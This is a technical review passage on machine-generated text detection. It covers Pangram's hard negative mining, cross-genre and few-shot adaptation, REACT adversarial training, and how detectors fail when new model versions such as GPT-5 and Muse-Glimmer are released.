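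Emi and Spero wrote prompts that produce an AI "mirror" of each human text in the training set. For a review, the prompt gives the business's name, the star rating and the length. For an essay, a language model suggests a title for the human essay, then writes a new one with that title and about the same length. Some prompts also supply the opening sentences, which pushes the model to imitate the original's style. Emi and Spero adjusted the prompts by hand for each genre and filtered out giveaways, such as an opening line that announces the essay. *MELD* (2026) describes another detector trained on matched texts, using 1.25 million AI rewrites that match scientific passages in topic, field, length and mathematical content.

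Emi and Spero first tried adding texts at random. Performance stopped improving at about 40,000 texts per genre, including the mirrors, or roughly 400,000 in total. Even with a million texts, accuracy did not rise above 98%. They then switched to a method called hard negative mining, in which the detector's mistakes determine what goes into the training set:

1. Train a detector on 40,000 texts per genre, half human and half mirrors.
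2. Run it on the large pool of human documents. Everything in the pool is human, so every flag is a false positive.
3. Pick up to 10,000 of these false positives at random from each genre.
4. Generate a mirror text for each one.
5. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set and train a new detector.
6. Repeat from the second step until the new detector is no better than the last.

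The false positive rate was measured on about 4 million human documents that had been set aside and never searched. Averaged over the genres, it fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles and from 1.81% to 0.02% on reviews.

Emi and Spero trained the detector on all of those genres except email, which they left out to see how it would handle an unseen genre. Its FPR on email fell from 6.60% to 0.00% after mining in the other genres. Elsewhere in the same document, they give an FPR of 0.8% on the full set of emails from the energy company Enron, also after mining and with email held out. They don't explain the difference, but both figures are far below 6.60%.

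The reported results for student writing, which had too few texts to mine, are similarly inconsistent. Emi and Spero write that performance did not change, but their figures show the FPR falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. If the figures are right, this is a second case of mining in some genres helping another, although student writing was in the original training set.

A detector can also lower its false positive rate by flagging less text overall, and Emi and Spero don't report how much AI text their detector caught before and after mining. The finished detector missed about 2% of AI-written emails, so it had not simply stopped flagging text. They also don't compare mined texts with an equal number of random ones on the same measure. They report the plateau at 40,000 texts in terms of loss and accuracy, but the mining results as false positive rates.

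### Why hard human examples may matter more than volume

A detector learns little from texts it already gets right. With the usual penalty for wrong scores, a human text that the detector gives a 0.1% probability of being AI-written adds a penalty of about 0.001, while one given 90% adds about 2.3, as much as 2,300 of the easy texts. Emi and Spero think training stalled because most batches contained only easy texts, which gave the detector almost nothing to correct.

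Difficult texts are also rare in a random sample. At an FPR of 2.29%, someone adding human texts at random would need about 440,000 to include 10,000 that the detector gets wrong, and would have to generate a mirror for all 440,000. With mining, the company finds the 10,000 first and generates mirrors only for those.

Adding wrongly flagged human texts to the training set could help with unseen genres, because the main fault in Shen and colleagues' detectors was that they recognised too narrow a range of writing as human. The texts a detector wrongly flags fall outside that range, perhaps because they are unusually formal or repetitive. A stiff, formulaic product review, for example, may have more in common with a business email than with most other reviews. Adding it with the label "human" trains the detector to accept this style as human, and adding its AI-written mirror keeps the detector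 from treating the topic or format as proof of human authorship.

The method can't find false positives in a kind of writing that isn't in the pool, and Emi and Spero say that student writing needs more data for this reason. It also searches only human texts, so it doesn't look for AI texts that the detector misses.

At a 1% false positive rate, Pangram's detector caught between 99.61% and 100% of texts from seven open models that Emi and Spero had not used in training, including Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Vicuna-13B. Some of these models are closely related to better-known ones. Vicuna-13B, for example, is a further-trained version of Llama 2, which generated some of the texts in Pangram's main benchmark. However, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram missed up to four in five abstracts rewritten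 by one newer model.

### When the genre is already in the training set

In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check on how far broad training data carries over. They trained detectors on RAID, which has eight genres and 11 generators, and tested them on CHEAT and M4. CHEAT consists of academic abstracts, a genre that RAID includes. M4 covers several genres, including informal ones such as Reddit posts. The table shows results in percent at the detectors' default thresholds.

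| Detector | Test set | AI texts caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | RAID | 98.9 | 11.8 |
| BERT | CHEAT | 99.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT | M4 | 58.7 | 25.8 |
| Sandhan and colleagues | RAID | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Sandhan and colleagues | CHEAT | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Sandhan and colleagues | M4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Their own detector uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give texts with the same label similar internal representations and texts with different labels dissimilar ones. It worked well on CHEAT. The team attributes this to the abstracts in RAID, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, an ordinary fine-tuned detector, had trained on the same abstracts and still flagged nearly half of the human-written abstracts in CHEAT as AI-generated.

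On M4, the contrastive detector flagged only 4% of AI-generated texts, compared with about 2% of human texts. Sandhan and colleagues point out that M4's texts are longer than RAID's and contain more digits and a wider range of characters. The generators differ too, so the change in genres may not explain all of the drop.

Sandhan and colleagues' method can adapt to a new generator using 25 of its texts. The detector compares each text with average representations of human and AI writing, and adaptation changes only the AI average. They report substantial gains on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Adapting this way wouldn't as directly help with human writing in a new genre that is wrongly flagged as AI, because the human average doesn't change.

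They conclude that a universal detector is infeasible with current methods. Their results come from one training dataset and fairly small models, so they are better evidence against relying on broad coverage alone than against every larger system. Pangram's results show how well a detector can do on texts by learners of English when its training set includes many such texts. Emi and Spero report that, with 165,000 of them in the pool, Pangram falsely flagged none of the 91 exam essays on which seven public detectors had an FPR close to 60%. On 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities, its FPR was 0.09%.

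### Where the two accounts conflict

Shen and colleagues agree with Emi and Spero that simply adding more text stops helping, but they disagree about whether a detector can learn to handle genres missing from its training set. Shen and colleagues write that no training set can cover every genre and that an owner must adapt the detector to each new one. Emi and Spero expect a larger pool with more genres to improve performance on unseen genres too.

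Both could be right about their own detectors. Shen and colleagues did no mining and had far less human text to search, while Emi and Spero held out a single genre. Results for one genre can be misleading because the MAGE detectors' TPRs ranged from 27.4% to 86.6% depending on which genre was held out, and email may be one of the easier ones. Settling the question would require holding out many genres in turn and comparing mined texts with the same number of random ones.

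Outside tests support Pangram's claim of a very low false positive rate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a June 2026 version of Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied sample of human writing, taken from web pages from before 2022, when very few contained AI text. An open model released by Pangram, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, possibly because of the sites' page templates. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages.

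Pangram 4 also caught more AI text than the open model, including 70.8% of non-English AI texts against the open model's 36.3%, so a stricter threshold alone doesn't explain the gap. Better training data could be the reason, but the two detectors may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mining.

Genre still affects Pangram's errors. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an overall FPR of 0.0041% and a miss rate of only 0.34% on AI texts, but averages like these can hide a difficult genre. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs in text extracted from PDF files. Resetting the threshold to an FPR of 0.1% on that material raised this to 65.6%. The default threshold was therefore too strict for proofs, but about a third of them still went undetected after the change.

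## How much does a small labelled sample of the new text help?

A few dozen to a few hundred labelled texts are often enough to make a detector fairly accurate on a new kind of text, but too few to show that its false positive rate on that text is low. In a comparison on four datasets, ordinary fine-tuning on 32 texts gave an average accuracy of 82%, and fine-tuning on 256 gave 95%. More elaborate training helped most when the sample was smallest.

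A detector's owner can use a small labelled sample either to reset the threshold, which is the score above which the detector flags a text, or to fine-tune the detector. Only fine-tuning changes the detector's weights, and therefore its scores.

### Resetting the threshold

The *MAGE* results showed that a new threshold can recover much of the loss on an unseen genre but little of the loss on an unseen generator. *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the training-free detector Binoculars on social-science texts, some of which GPT-3.5 had polished. Binoculars had an F1 of 0.792 with a threshold chosen on social-science texts, but 0.658 with one chosen on science and engineering texts.

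Fitting a detector's threshold to a small labelled sample doesn't change how the detector ranks texts. *Fight Poison with Poison* reports that Binoculars was about 87% accurate on the OUTFOX student essays after its threshold was fitted to a small sample, but that it caught only 0.5% of the AI essays at a 1% false positive rate. About one human essay in a hundred must have scored as more AI-like than nearly all the AI essays, so any threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those human essays would also miss nearly all the AI ones.

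There is also a statistical limit. Suppose a school collects 100 essays that its students certainly wrote themselves, and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them, so that the detector flags none. If the true FPR at that threshold were 3%, each essay would have had a 97% chance of escaping a flag. The chance of all 100 escaping would be

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

A detector that flags none of 100 human-written essays could therefore still have a true FPR of about 3% at the 95% confidence level, or 30 false accusations per thousand honest students. The result is weak evidence for an FPR of 1%, because a detector with a higher rate could easily pass this test. A detector with an FPR of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of the 100 essays.

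If a detector flags none of the human texts in a sample, its FPR could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of those texts. With 20 texts, that limit is about 14%. Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 human texts with no false flags, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the sample resembles the texts the detector will judge later. AI texts don't count towards these totals, because only human texts can be falsely flagged.

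### Fine-tuning on an opponent's own text

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a news generator called Grover and considered a platform that has plenty of genuine news but only a few fake articles, taken from accounts it has blocked. The detector was an earlier copy of Grover with a classification layer added. It had to identify articles generated by Grover-Mega, the largest of three versions, with 1.5 billion parameters.

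The detector was about 92% accurate when trained on 5,000 Grover-Mega articles and 5,000 human ones. With very few Grover-Mega articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. The team then added articles from a smaller Grover to keep the total at 5,000 AI texts. This raised accuracy to about 78%, and accuracy climbed towards 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew. In further experiments with more than 5,000 examples, it reached 98%.

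Text from a model closely related to the generator therefore helped more than a small sample of the generator's own text. The small sample may have failed partly because the training data was imbalanced. A detector trained on thousands of human articles and a few dozen AI ones can classify nearly all of them correctly by labelling every article human.

The detector's underlying model also mattered. With all 5,000 Grover-Mega articles, BERT-Large was only 68.0% accurate, while a Grover model of about the same size reached 79.5%. Zellers and colleagues conclude that a good detector needs to process text much as the generator does. That is difficult when the generator is a commercial model with secret weights.

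Rodriguez and colleagues had better results with a small sample in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (2022). They adapted a detector trained on physics papers to biomedical ones, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough for good performance. This is closer to the usual advice, because they started with a working detector. But GPT-2 was the generator in both fields, so the detector had to adapt to a new subject and not a new generator.

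### Comparing styles without retraining

A small sample can also serve as a reference for comparison. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) used Reddit comments by five million people to train a model that turns a batch of short texts into a list of numbers describing their style. The model learned to produce similar numbers for comments that one person wrote at different times, and different numbers for comments by different people. Since a person's topics change over the years, the numbers should reflect style more than subject matter.

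To detect ChatGPT's writing, a user gives the model a handful of texts known to come from ChatGPT and a batch of texts of unknown origin. The model turns each set into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The model's weights stay fixed, so the user doesn't have to retrain it for a new generator.

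The team tested this on text from several generators, including Llama-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. To make some of the text hard to recognise, the prompt asked for an Amazon review in the style of a particular human reviewer. The main measure was a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.5. With ten texts in each batch, the best version of the method scored 0.968, which means it caught about 94% of the AI batches, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 1%. This version was trained on text from Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange, and on no text collected from language models.

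Updating a detector's weights worked much less well than comparing texts with the sample. MAML, a form of meta-learning that fits a new detector to each sample, scored only 0.685, while a comparison method trained on older generators scored 0.948. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that MAML overfits such small samples, though its detector could also read only 512 tokens at a time. Shen and colleagues used a similar form of meta-learning to adapt a detector to ten texts of each kind, but gained little until they combined the adapted detector with the original.

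These results are for batches of up to ten texts by one author, each about 128 tokens long. A moderator can assemble such a batch from a social media account, but a teacher may have only one essay. With smaller batches, the best score fell to 0.886, equivalent to catching about 77% on average. Performance also dropped when DIPPER paraphrased the unknown texts. Comparing them with both the original sample and a paraphrased copy of it recovered part of the loss, but the user has to anticipate the paraphrasing.

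*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) describes another weakness: such models tend to mix style with topic. If someone writes only about chess, a model can identify them as easily by subject as by style. If a user's ChatGPT samples are all about one topic, the model might therefore give high scores to human texts on that topic.

### Adding a generator to a detector that names its source

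Some detectors also identify which generator wrote a text. Liu and colleagues studied how such a detector learns to recognise a new generator when most of its old training data is no longer available. They collected academic and encyclopedia texts and had five generators polish them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral and Moonshot. The detector first learned to tell human text and the output of four generators apart, then had to learn to recognise the fifth.

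In one experiment, the detector saw only 1, 5 or 20 texts from each source, old and new. Its weights stayed fixed, and Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using its internal representations:

- **Averages.** The method averages the sample texts from each source and assigns a new text to the nearest average. This gave the most stable results.
- **A learned comparison.** A small network learns to judge how well a text matches each source. Results varied widely, probably because the network had too many inputs for so few examples.
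- **Invented examples.** The method uses what it knows about the old sources to estimate how texts from the new one vary, then draws extra artificial examples. This did relatively poorly.

Increasing the labelled sample from 1 text to 20 brought only a limited improvement. Detectors generally performed poorly on social-science texts, and their performance dropped sharply when two new generators were introduced at once.

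In the other experiment, old text was scarce rather than new text. The new generator supplied as many texts as each earlier source had. Some methods could keep a small stock of old texts for rehearsal, and the paper gives its size as fewer than 100 texts in one place and 100 per source in another. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 across all six sources, averaged over three academic fields.

| Method | What it does | One new generator | Two new generators |
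|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Trains on the new texts | 0.599 | 0.460 |
| LwF | Also penalises changes in the detector's old outputs | 0.600 | 0.460 |
| iCaRL | Also rehearses stored old texts | 0.663 | 0.490 |
| BiC | Also corrects a bias towards the new generators | 0.662 | 0.491 |
| Training on everything at once | Uses all the old and new texts | 0.840 | 0.840 |

Keeping some old texts closed only about a quarter of the gap between plain fine-tuning and training on everything. Combining the techniques did no better than iCaRL alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to forgetting of the earlier sources, but they don't report F1 for each source, so it could also come from learning the new generator badly. The update made only one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate.

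Naming a text's source is much harder than telling human from AI text. On the easier task, RoBERTa detectors trained on one of the five generators had an F1 between 0.88 and 0.99 on the others, without any adaptation. A detector that only separates human from AI text may therefore lose less performance than the table shows when a generator is added. When Liu and colleagues added a few labelled texts from the new source, performance improved by an average of 13.2% on human-or-AI classification of Llama 3.1's text, but by only 3.7% on naming the source of social-science texts.

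### Adversarial training on 32 to 256 texts

Fine-tuning on a small sample leaves a detector easy to fool, because a few dozen texts contain few of the ways someone might disguise AI writing. REACT, the method in *Fight Poison with Poison* (May 2026), uses an attacker to generate more disguises. It trains a RoBERTa detector on a total of 32, 64, 128 or 256 labelled texts, with three ordinary passes through them followed by three with the attacker.

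For each text in the sample, a step of adversarial training goes like this:

1. A second, smaller detector stands in for the real one, whose weights the attacker can't see. It scores a pool of texts and picks out the one that looks most human and the one that looks most AI-written.
2. A language model, Llama 3.2 3B, rewrites the current text. The prompt tells it to imitate the human-looking example and avoid the style of the other.
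3. The real detector labels the rewrite, and the stand-in trains to predict that label.
4. The real detector trains on the original text and the rewrite.
5. The rewrite joins the pool, so that it can serve as an example later.

The detector's loss has two terms. Let $x$ be a text with the correct label $y$, let $\tilde{x}$ be its rewrite, and let $P$ be the probability that the detector gives a label. The first term penalises wrong classifications:

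$$L_1 = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; 0.5\,\log P(\text{AI} \mid \tilde{x})$$

The factor of 0.5 keeps the rewrites, which all carry the label "AI", from dominating the training. The second term concerns the detector's internal representations. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between those of the text and its rewrite, then

$$L_2 = \begin{cases}\max(0,\;0.9-c) & \text{if } x \text{ is an AI text}\\ \max(0,\;c-0.3) & \text{if } x \text{ is a human text}\end{cases}$$

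Training minimises $L_1 + 1.2\,L_2$. Suppose a text and its rewrite have a similarity of 0.7. If the original is AI-written, the second term is 0.2 and training increases the similarity. If a person wrote the original, the term is 0.4 and training reduces the similarity. This works on one pair at a time, whereas many similar methods need a large batch of contrasting texts, which a small sample can't provide.

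### What the extra training adds

The team tested REACT on samples from DetectRL, OUTFOX, RAID and SemEval, using three random samples of each size. Its average F1 was 93.72, 4.95 points above that of GREATER, the best of the eight other detectors. The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent. Binoculars used the labelled texts only to set its threshold.

| Labelled texts | Binoculars | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | REACT |
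|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| 64 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 93.1 |
| 128 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| 256 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 96.4 |

Binoculars gained almost nothing from a larger sample, since 32 texts were enough to find an accurate threshold. Fine-tuning was worse than Binoculars with 32 texts, about equal with 64 and clearly better from 128 upwards. REACT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 8.6 points to 1.4 as the sample grew, so an owner who can label 256 texts needs REACT much less, at least for unaltered text.

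On DetectRL, REACT's lead almost disappeared with 64 texts. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 86.08% with 32 texts to 99.43% with 64, while REACT's rose from 99.46% to 99.82%. The jump suggests that the dataset contains an easy cue, perhaps the chat-style introductions in some of its AI texts. RoBERTa then fell to 95.54% with 128 texts, and its results there varied widely between random samples, so a user with only one sample would not know whether it was a lucky one. REACT's results usually varied less.

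RAID was much harder, probably because 32 texts can't cover all its generators and genres. REACT's accuracy there was 79.3% with 32 training texts and 84.6% with 64, both below the 86.4% of Fast-DetectGPT, a training-free detector with a fitted threshold. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where REACT trained on 32 texts caught 33.1% of AI texts on average and Fast-DetectGPT caught 70.0%. With 256 training texts, REACT caught 83.3%.

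Averaged over all datasets and sample sizes, REACT caught 80.8% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate, against 76.3% for GREATER and 73.1% for ordinary RoBERTa. The team set the thresholds for that rate using the 1,000 human texts in each test set. Someone with only 32 labelled texts could train the same detector but could not reliably set its threshold.

REACT's advantage was clearer on altered text. The team used four attacks: replacing some words, paraphrasing with DIPPER, translating into German and back, and having DeepSeek V3.2 imitate human examples. On average, 10.04% of the AI texts that REACT had caught escaped it after an attack, which was 3.66 percentage points lower than for the best other detector in each setting. With 256 OUTFOX texts, where REACT and ordinary RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on unaltered essays, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against REACT and 16.4%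 against RoBERTa. But with the same number of SemEval texts, the rates were 14.3% and 15.1%.

The benefit depends on good adversarial examples. When the team replaced the two retrieved examples with a plain instruction to write like a human, the detector trained on 256 RAID texts did worse than RoBERTa with no adversarial training. Attacks on it succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 28.5% for RoBERTa and 20.1% for the full method.

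### The label on rewritten human text

REACT's attacker rewrites the human texts in the sample as well as the AI ones, and REACT trains its detector to label both kinds of rewrite "AI". A second loss term reinforces this by pushing each human text away from its own rewrite. DAMAGE instead keeps the label "human" on a human text that a tool has reworded.

This suits an owner who wants to find any AI rewording, but like RADAR's training, it risks flagging essays that students wrote themselves and then polished with software. The attacks altered only AI texts, so the results don't show how often that would happen.

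### Testing on a dataset outside the sample

The team also trained detectors on OUTFOX essays and tested them on HC3 answers. REACT averaged 86.60% accuracy, compared with 52.37% for ordinary RoBERTa, and none of the other trained detectors averaged above 53%. The number of OUTFOX essays made almost no difference to REACT, which was 87.0% accurate after training on 32 essays and 87.1% after 256.

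This is a large gain on a genre the detector had no examples of. The team thinks the varied rewrites make the detector less likely to rely on peculiarities of one dataset. But the result comes from one pair of datasets, and both include AI text from ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about new genres than about unseen generators.

The comparison also used a fixed threshold of 0.5. The team gives no AUROC for HC3 and did not try resetting the thresholds, so doing that with a few labelled HC3 texts might close some of the gap. The result for RADAR, one of the rival detectors, also looks unreliable because its accuracy was exactly 35.40% at every sample size and did not vary between random samples. That would be very unlikely if the team had retrained it each time.

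## What happens when the training set is extended at every model release?

A detector retrained at every release catches nearly all the text from each new model, but before retraining it may catch almost none. In a test on 23 model versions, detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the text from most new ones, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Covering all versions at once is also hard. Separate detectors for each version produce many false flags unless the owner makes the thresholds stricter, and a single detector trained on all versions misses more AI text.

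### A test on 23 model versions

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026), Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno simulated a journal that screens its submissions. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a general science journal. Each model first condensed the abstract into a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract. The versions, 14 from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, were released between June 2023 and August 2026, about one every seven weeks.

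The published abstracts had straight quotation marks and double hyphens where the models used curved quotation marks and dashes. A detector could have learned to classify texts by these characters alone, so the two researchers converted all the texts to the same plain characters.

The study fine-tuned RoBERTa on 3,164 papers and tested it on 791 others, repeating this with ten random splits. Each detector was trained on every training paper's human abstract and one rewrite of it, so the detectors differed only in which model versions had written the rewrites. The threshold was set to flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts from the same journal. These conditions favoured the detectors, which never had to classify text from an unfamiliar genre.

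### Between a release and the next update

Detectors trained only on text from the model version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%, compared with 99.3% for those also trained on text from all the vendor's earlier versions. An owner who could retrain on the day of each release would therefore lose very little by keeping the older text in the training set.

Usually, though, text from a new version arrives before anyone has collected training data for it. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this by training detectors only on text from a vendor's earlier versions. Of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study, 18 were still fairly easy to detect, with TPRs of at least 85.5% and a median of 95.4%. TPRs were much lower for the other two, GPT-5 (26.6%) and Muse-Glimmer (3.8%). Muse-Glimmer is the first open model in the family that followed Meta's Llama.

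Detection therefore held up through several model releases and then collapsed with one, rather than declining steadily. A new architecture did not reliably predict a collapse. Detectors trained on earlier versions still caught 94.7% of rewrites by Qwen3 and 99.2% of those by Llama 4 Maverick, although both models had new architectures.

Loosening the threshold to 5% FPR helped only partly, with the detectors catching 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector that only checks which words occur in each sentence did even worse at 1% FPR, catching 4.4% and 1.8%, so the collapse isn't limited to RoBERTa.

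The researchers also tried two other prompts on 500 of the abstracts, one asking the model to rewrite the text in academic language and the other asking it to improve clarity and coherence. The table gives the TPR (%) at 1% FPR for detectors trained on the new version and for those trained only on the vendor's earlier versions.

| Prompt and number of abstracts | GPT-5, trained on it | GPT-5, earlier versions only | Muse-Glimmer, trained on it | Muse-Glimmer, earlier versions only |
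|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, 4,000 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 97.4 | 3.8 |
| Two-stage, 500 | 99.0 | 10.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| Academic language, 500 | 93.7 | 5.8 | 77.1 | 15.3 |
| Clarity and coherence, 500 | 95.1 | 7.9 | 75.3 | 7.1 |

Both collapses occurred with every prompt. The smaller experiments also show that training a detector on the same model version it is tested on does not guarantee good detection. With 500 abstracts, the median TPR of detectors trained this way was 97.3% for the two-stage prompt but 75.9% for the request to improve clarity, perhaps because a light edit keeps more of the human wording.

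### Is the first version of a family enough?

Retraining less often would save money. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed training a detector on only the first version of each model family and relying on it to recognise later versions. They built a benchmark of 29 versions from seven families, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated about every three months. Each version generated 150 texts in each of five genres.

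All 14 existing detectors tested had trouble with changes in model version. The training-free detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released about seven months later. Its AUROC differed by less than 0.04 between Claude 3 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3 Opus, so moving to the next version of the small model affected this detector more than moving to a larger model of the same generation.

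The team summarises how well a detector copes with a family in one number:

$$\text{EMG} = 100\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma + 1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in AUROC between a base version and each of the others, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those changes. A detector that loses 0.1 on each of four versions scores −10. A detector that loses nothing on three versions and 0.4 on the fourth has the same average loss but gets a better score, about −8.5, because its $\sigma$ is larger. The measure is therefore a poor guide to sudden failures like those on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

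Yu and colleagues report that adding a family's first version to the training data substantially improves detection of later ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested a similar policy over a longer period. They trained a detector on each vendor's earliest version and never updated it. The detector trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later, but the one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onwards. The policy can work for a long time, but the next release may not resemble the first. Most of the models in *EvoBench* date from before 2025, so it could not have included the drop in detection at GPT-5.

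### Newer training data does not cover older models

An owner who replaces the old training data at each release can end up with a detector that misses nearly all rewrites by an older model. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 versions (Luna, Sol and Terra) caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4. Replacement would work if newer models did everything older ones do and more. David's results gave some support to that idea, since detectors trained on newer OpenAI models usually transferred better to older ones than the reverse.

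The comparison covered 104 pairs of model versions, with each pair from the same vendor but released on different dates. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites. Detectors trained on the newer version did only slightly better on the older version's rewrites, catching fewer than half in 41 pairs.

Closeness in release date often mattered more than a shared vendor. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, released the same month, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4.

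Journals and schools need to detect text from older models because not everyone switches to the newest one, and some open models remain available indefinitely. A publisher checking papers from earlier years would also find text from models that few people still use. The detector's owner therefore needs to keep covering old models while adding new ones.

### One detector per version, or one for all?

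Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways to cover all 23 versions. The first, which they call the union, runs 23 detectors, each trained on one version, and flags an abstract if any of them does. The second, which they call the pooled detector, is a single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all the versions.

The union caught at least 98.6% of rewrites by every version but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, or about one in eight. Each detector had a threshold set for an FPR of 1%, so a human abstract had a 99% chance of passing any one of them. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one detector would flag it would be

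$$1 - 0.99^{23} \approx 0.206$$

or 20.6%. The actual figure was lower because some human abstracts set off several detectors at once. The errors still added up, and the FPR rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23. Most journals would find that unacceptable, and it would keep rising with each release.

The pooled detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts. Its median miss rate across the versions was 2.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included rewrites by that model. One likely reason is that it trained on the same number of texts as every other detector, so its 3,164 rewrites were divided among 23 versions and only about 138 came from Muse-Glimmer.

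The comparison so far is unfair to the union, which had a much higher FPR. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore set a single threshold for the union. They converted each detector's score into a percentile among its scores on human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 percentiles, and set the threshold so that 1% of human abstracts exceeded it. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | FPR | Median TPR | TPR on GPT-4 | TPR on Muse-Glimmer |
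|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union, 23 separate thresholds | 11.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Union, one overall threshold | 1.1 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 83.6 |
| Pooled detector | 0.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 66.2 |

The union matched or beat the pooled detector on every version at nearly the same FPR. It had an advantage, since its 23 detectors were trained on 23 times as many rewrites in total. It also takes more computation, because every submission must pass through all 23 detectors.

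Setting the overall threshold also requires many human texts. If the detectors' errors were independent, each detector could flag only about 0.04% of human abstracts to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. Nakajima and Mizuno had 30,925 human abstracts for this, but a detector owner with a few hundred could not set such strict thresholds reliably.

### More text did not rescue the pooled detector

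To try to improve the pooled detector, Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on all the rewrites instead of one per paper, balancing each batch between human and AI text. The new detectors missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, slightly more than before, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% across the ten random splits.

They trained 230 such detectors, ten for each number of versions from 1 to 23. For 22 of them, training failed so badly that the median TPR on the versions in their own training data was below 50%. None of the pooled detectors trained on one rewrite per paper failed like this.

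More text might still help with a different training schedule or more human abstracts. The team kept the learning rate and the number of passes through the data the same, even with up to 23 times as much AI text. Keeping the batches balanced also meant that each human abstract appeared up to 92 times during training instead of four.

Adding other vendors' text helped with the sudden break at Muse-Glimmer but not the one at GPT-5. A pooled detector trained on the 11 versions released before GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, almost exactly the same as one trained only on earlier OpenAI versions. A pooled detector trained on the 22 versions other than Muse-Glimmer caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for one trained only on Meta's Llama models. Training on all the rewrites helped somewhat with these still-unseen versions, raising detection to 35.6% for GPT-5 and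 51.1% for Muse-Glimmer.

Further training can also reduce a pooled detector's false positives. David trained detectors further on the human texts that looked most like AI writing and the AI texts that looked most human, then set thresholds that took text length into account. This cut the false positive rate by up to a factor of four, from about 1% to 0.25%, while the detectors still caught 90% of AI texts. The extra training resembles Pangram's search for its own false positives, but it also uses AI texts that are hard to detect.

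### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Commercial detectors have far more training data than any of these. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, the default version in September 2026, on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each model version. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to analyse submissions to one of its 2026 tracks and rejected 178 of them without review, 18.4% of the total.

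Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. It missed about 32% of the rewrites overall, but the miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it "fully human-written", so "AI-assisted" counted as a detection.

The share of text that Pangram missed had no clear relationship with the model's release date. Pangram found GPT-5 the easiest to detect, although detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier versions had failed on it. The company had had a year to collect text from GPT-5. Muse-Glimmer was only about a month old, and Pangram may not have trained on it yet, but the company keeps its training data secret. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites may also be harder to detect in general, since even detectors trained on them caught slightly fewer than usual.

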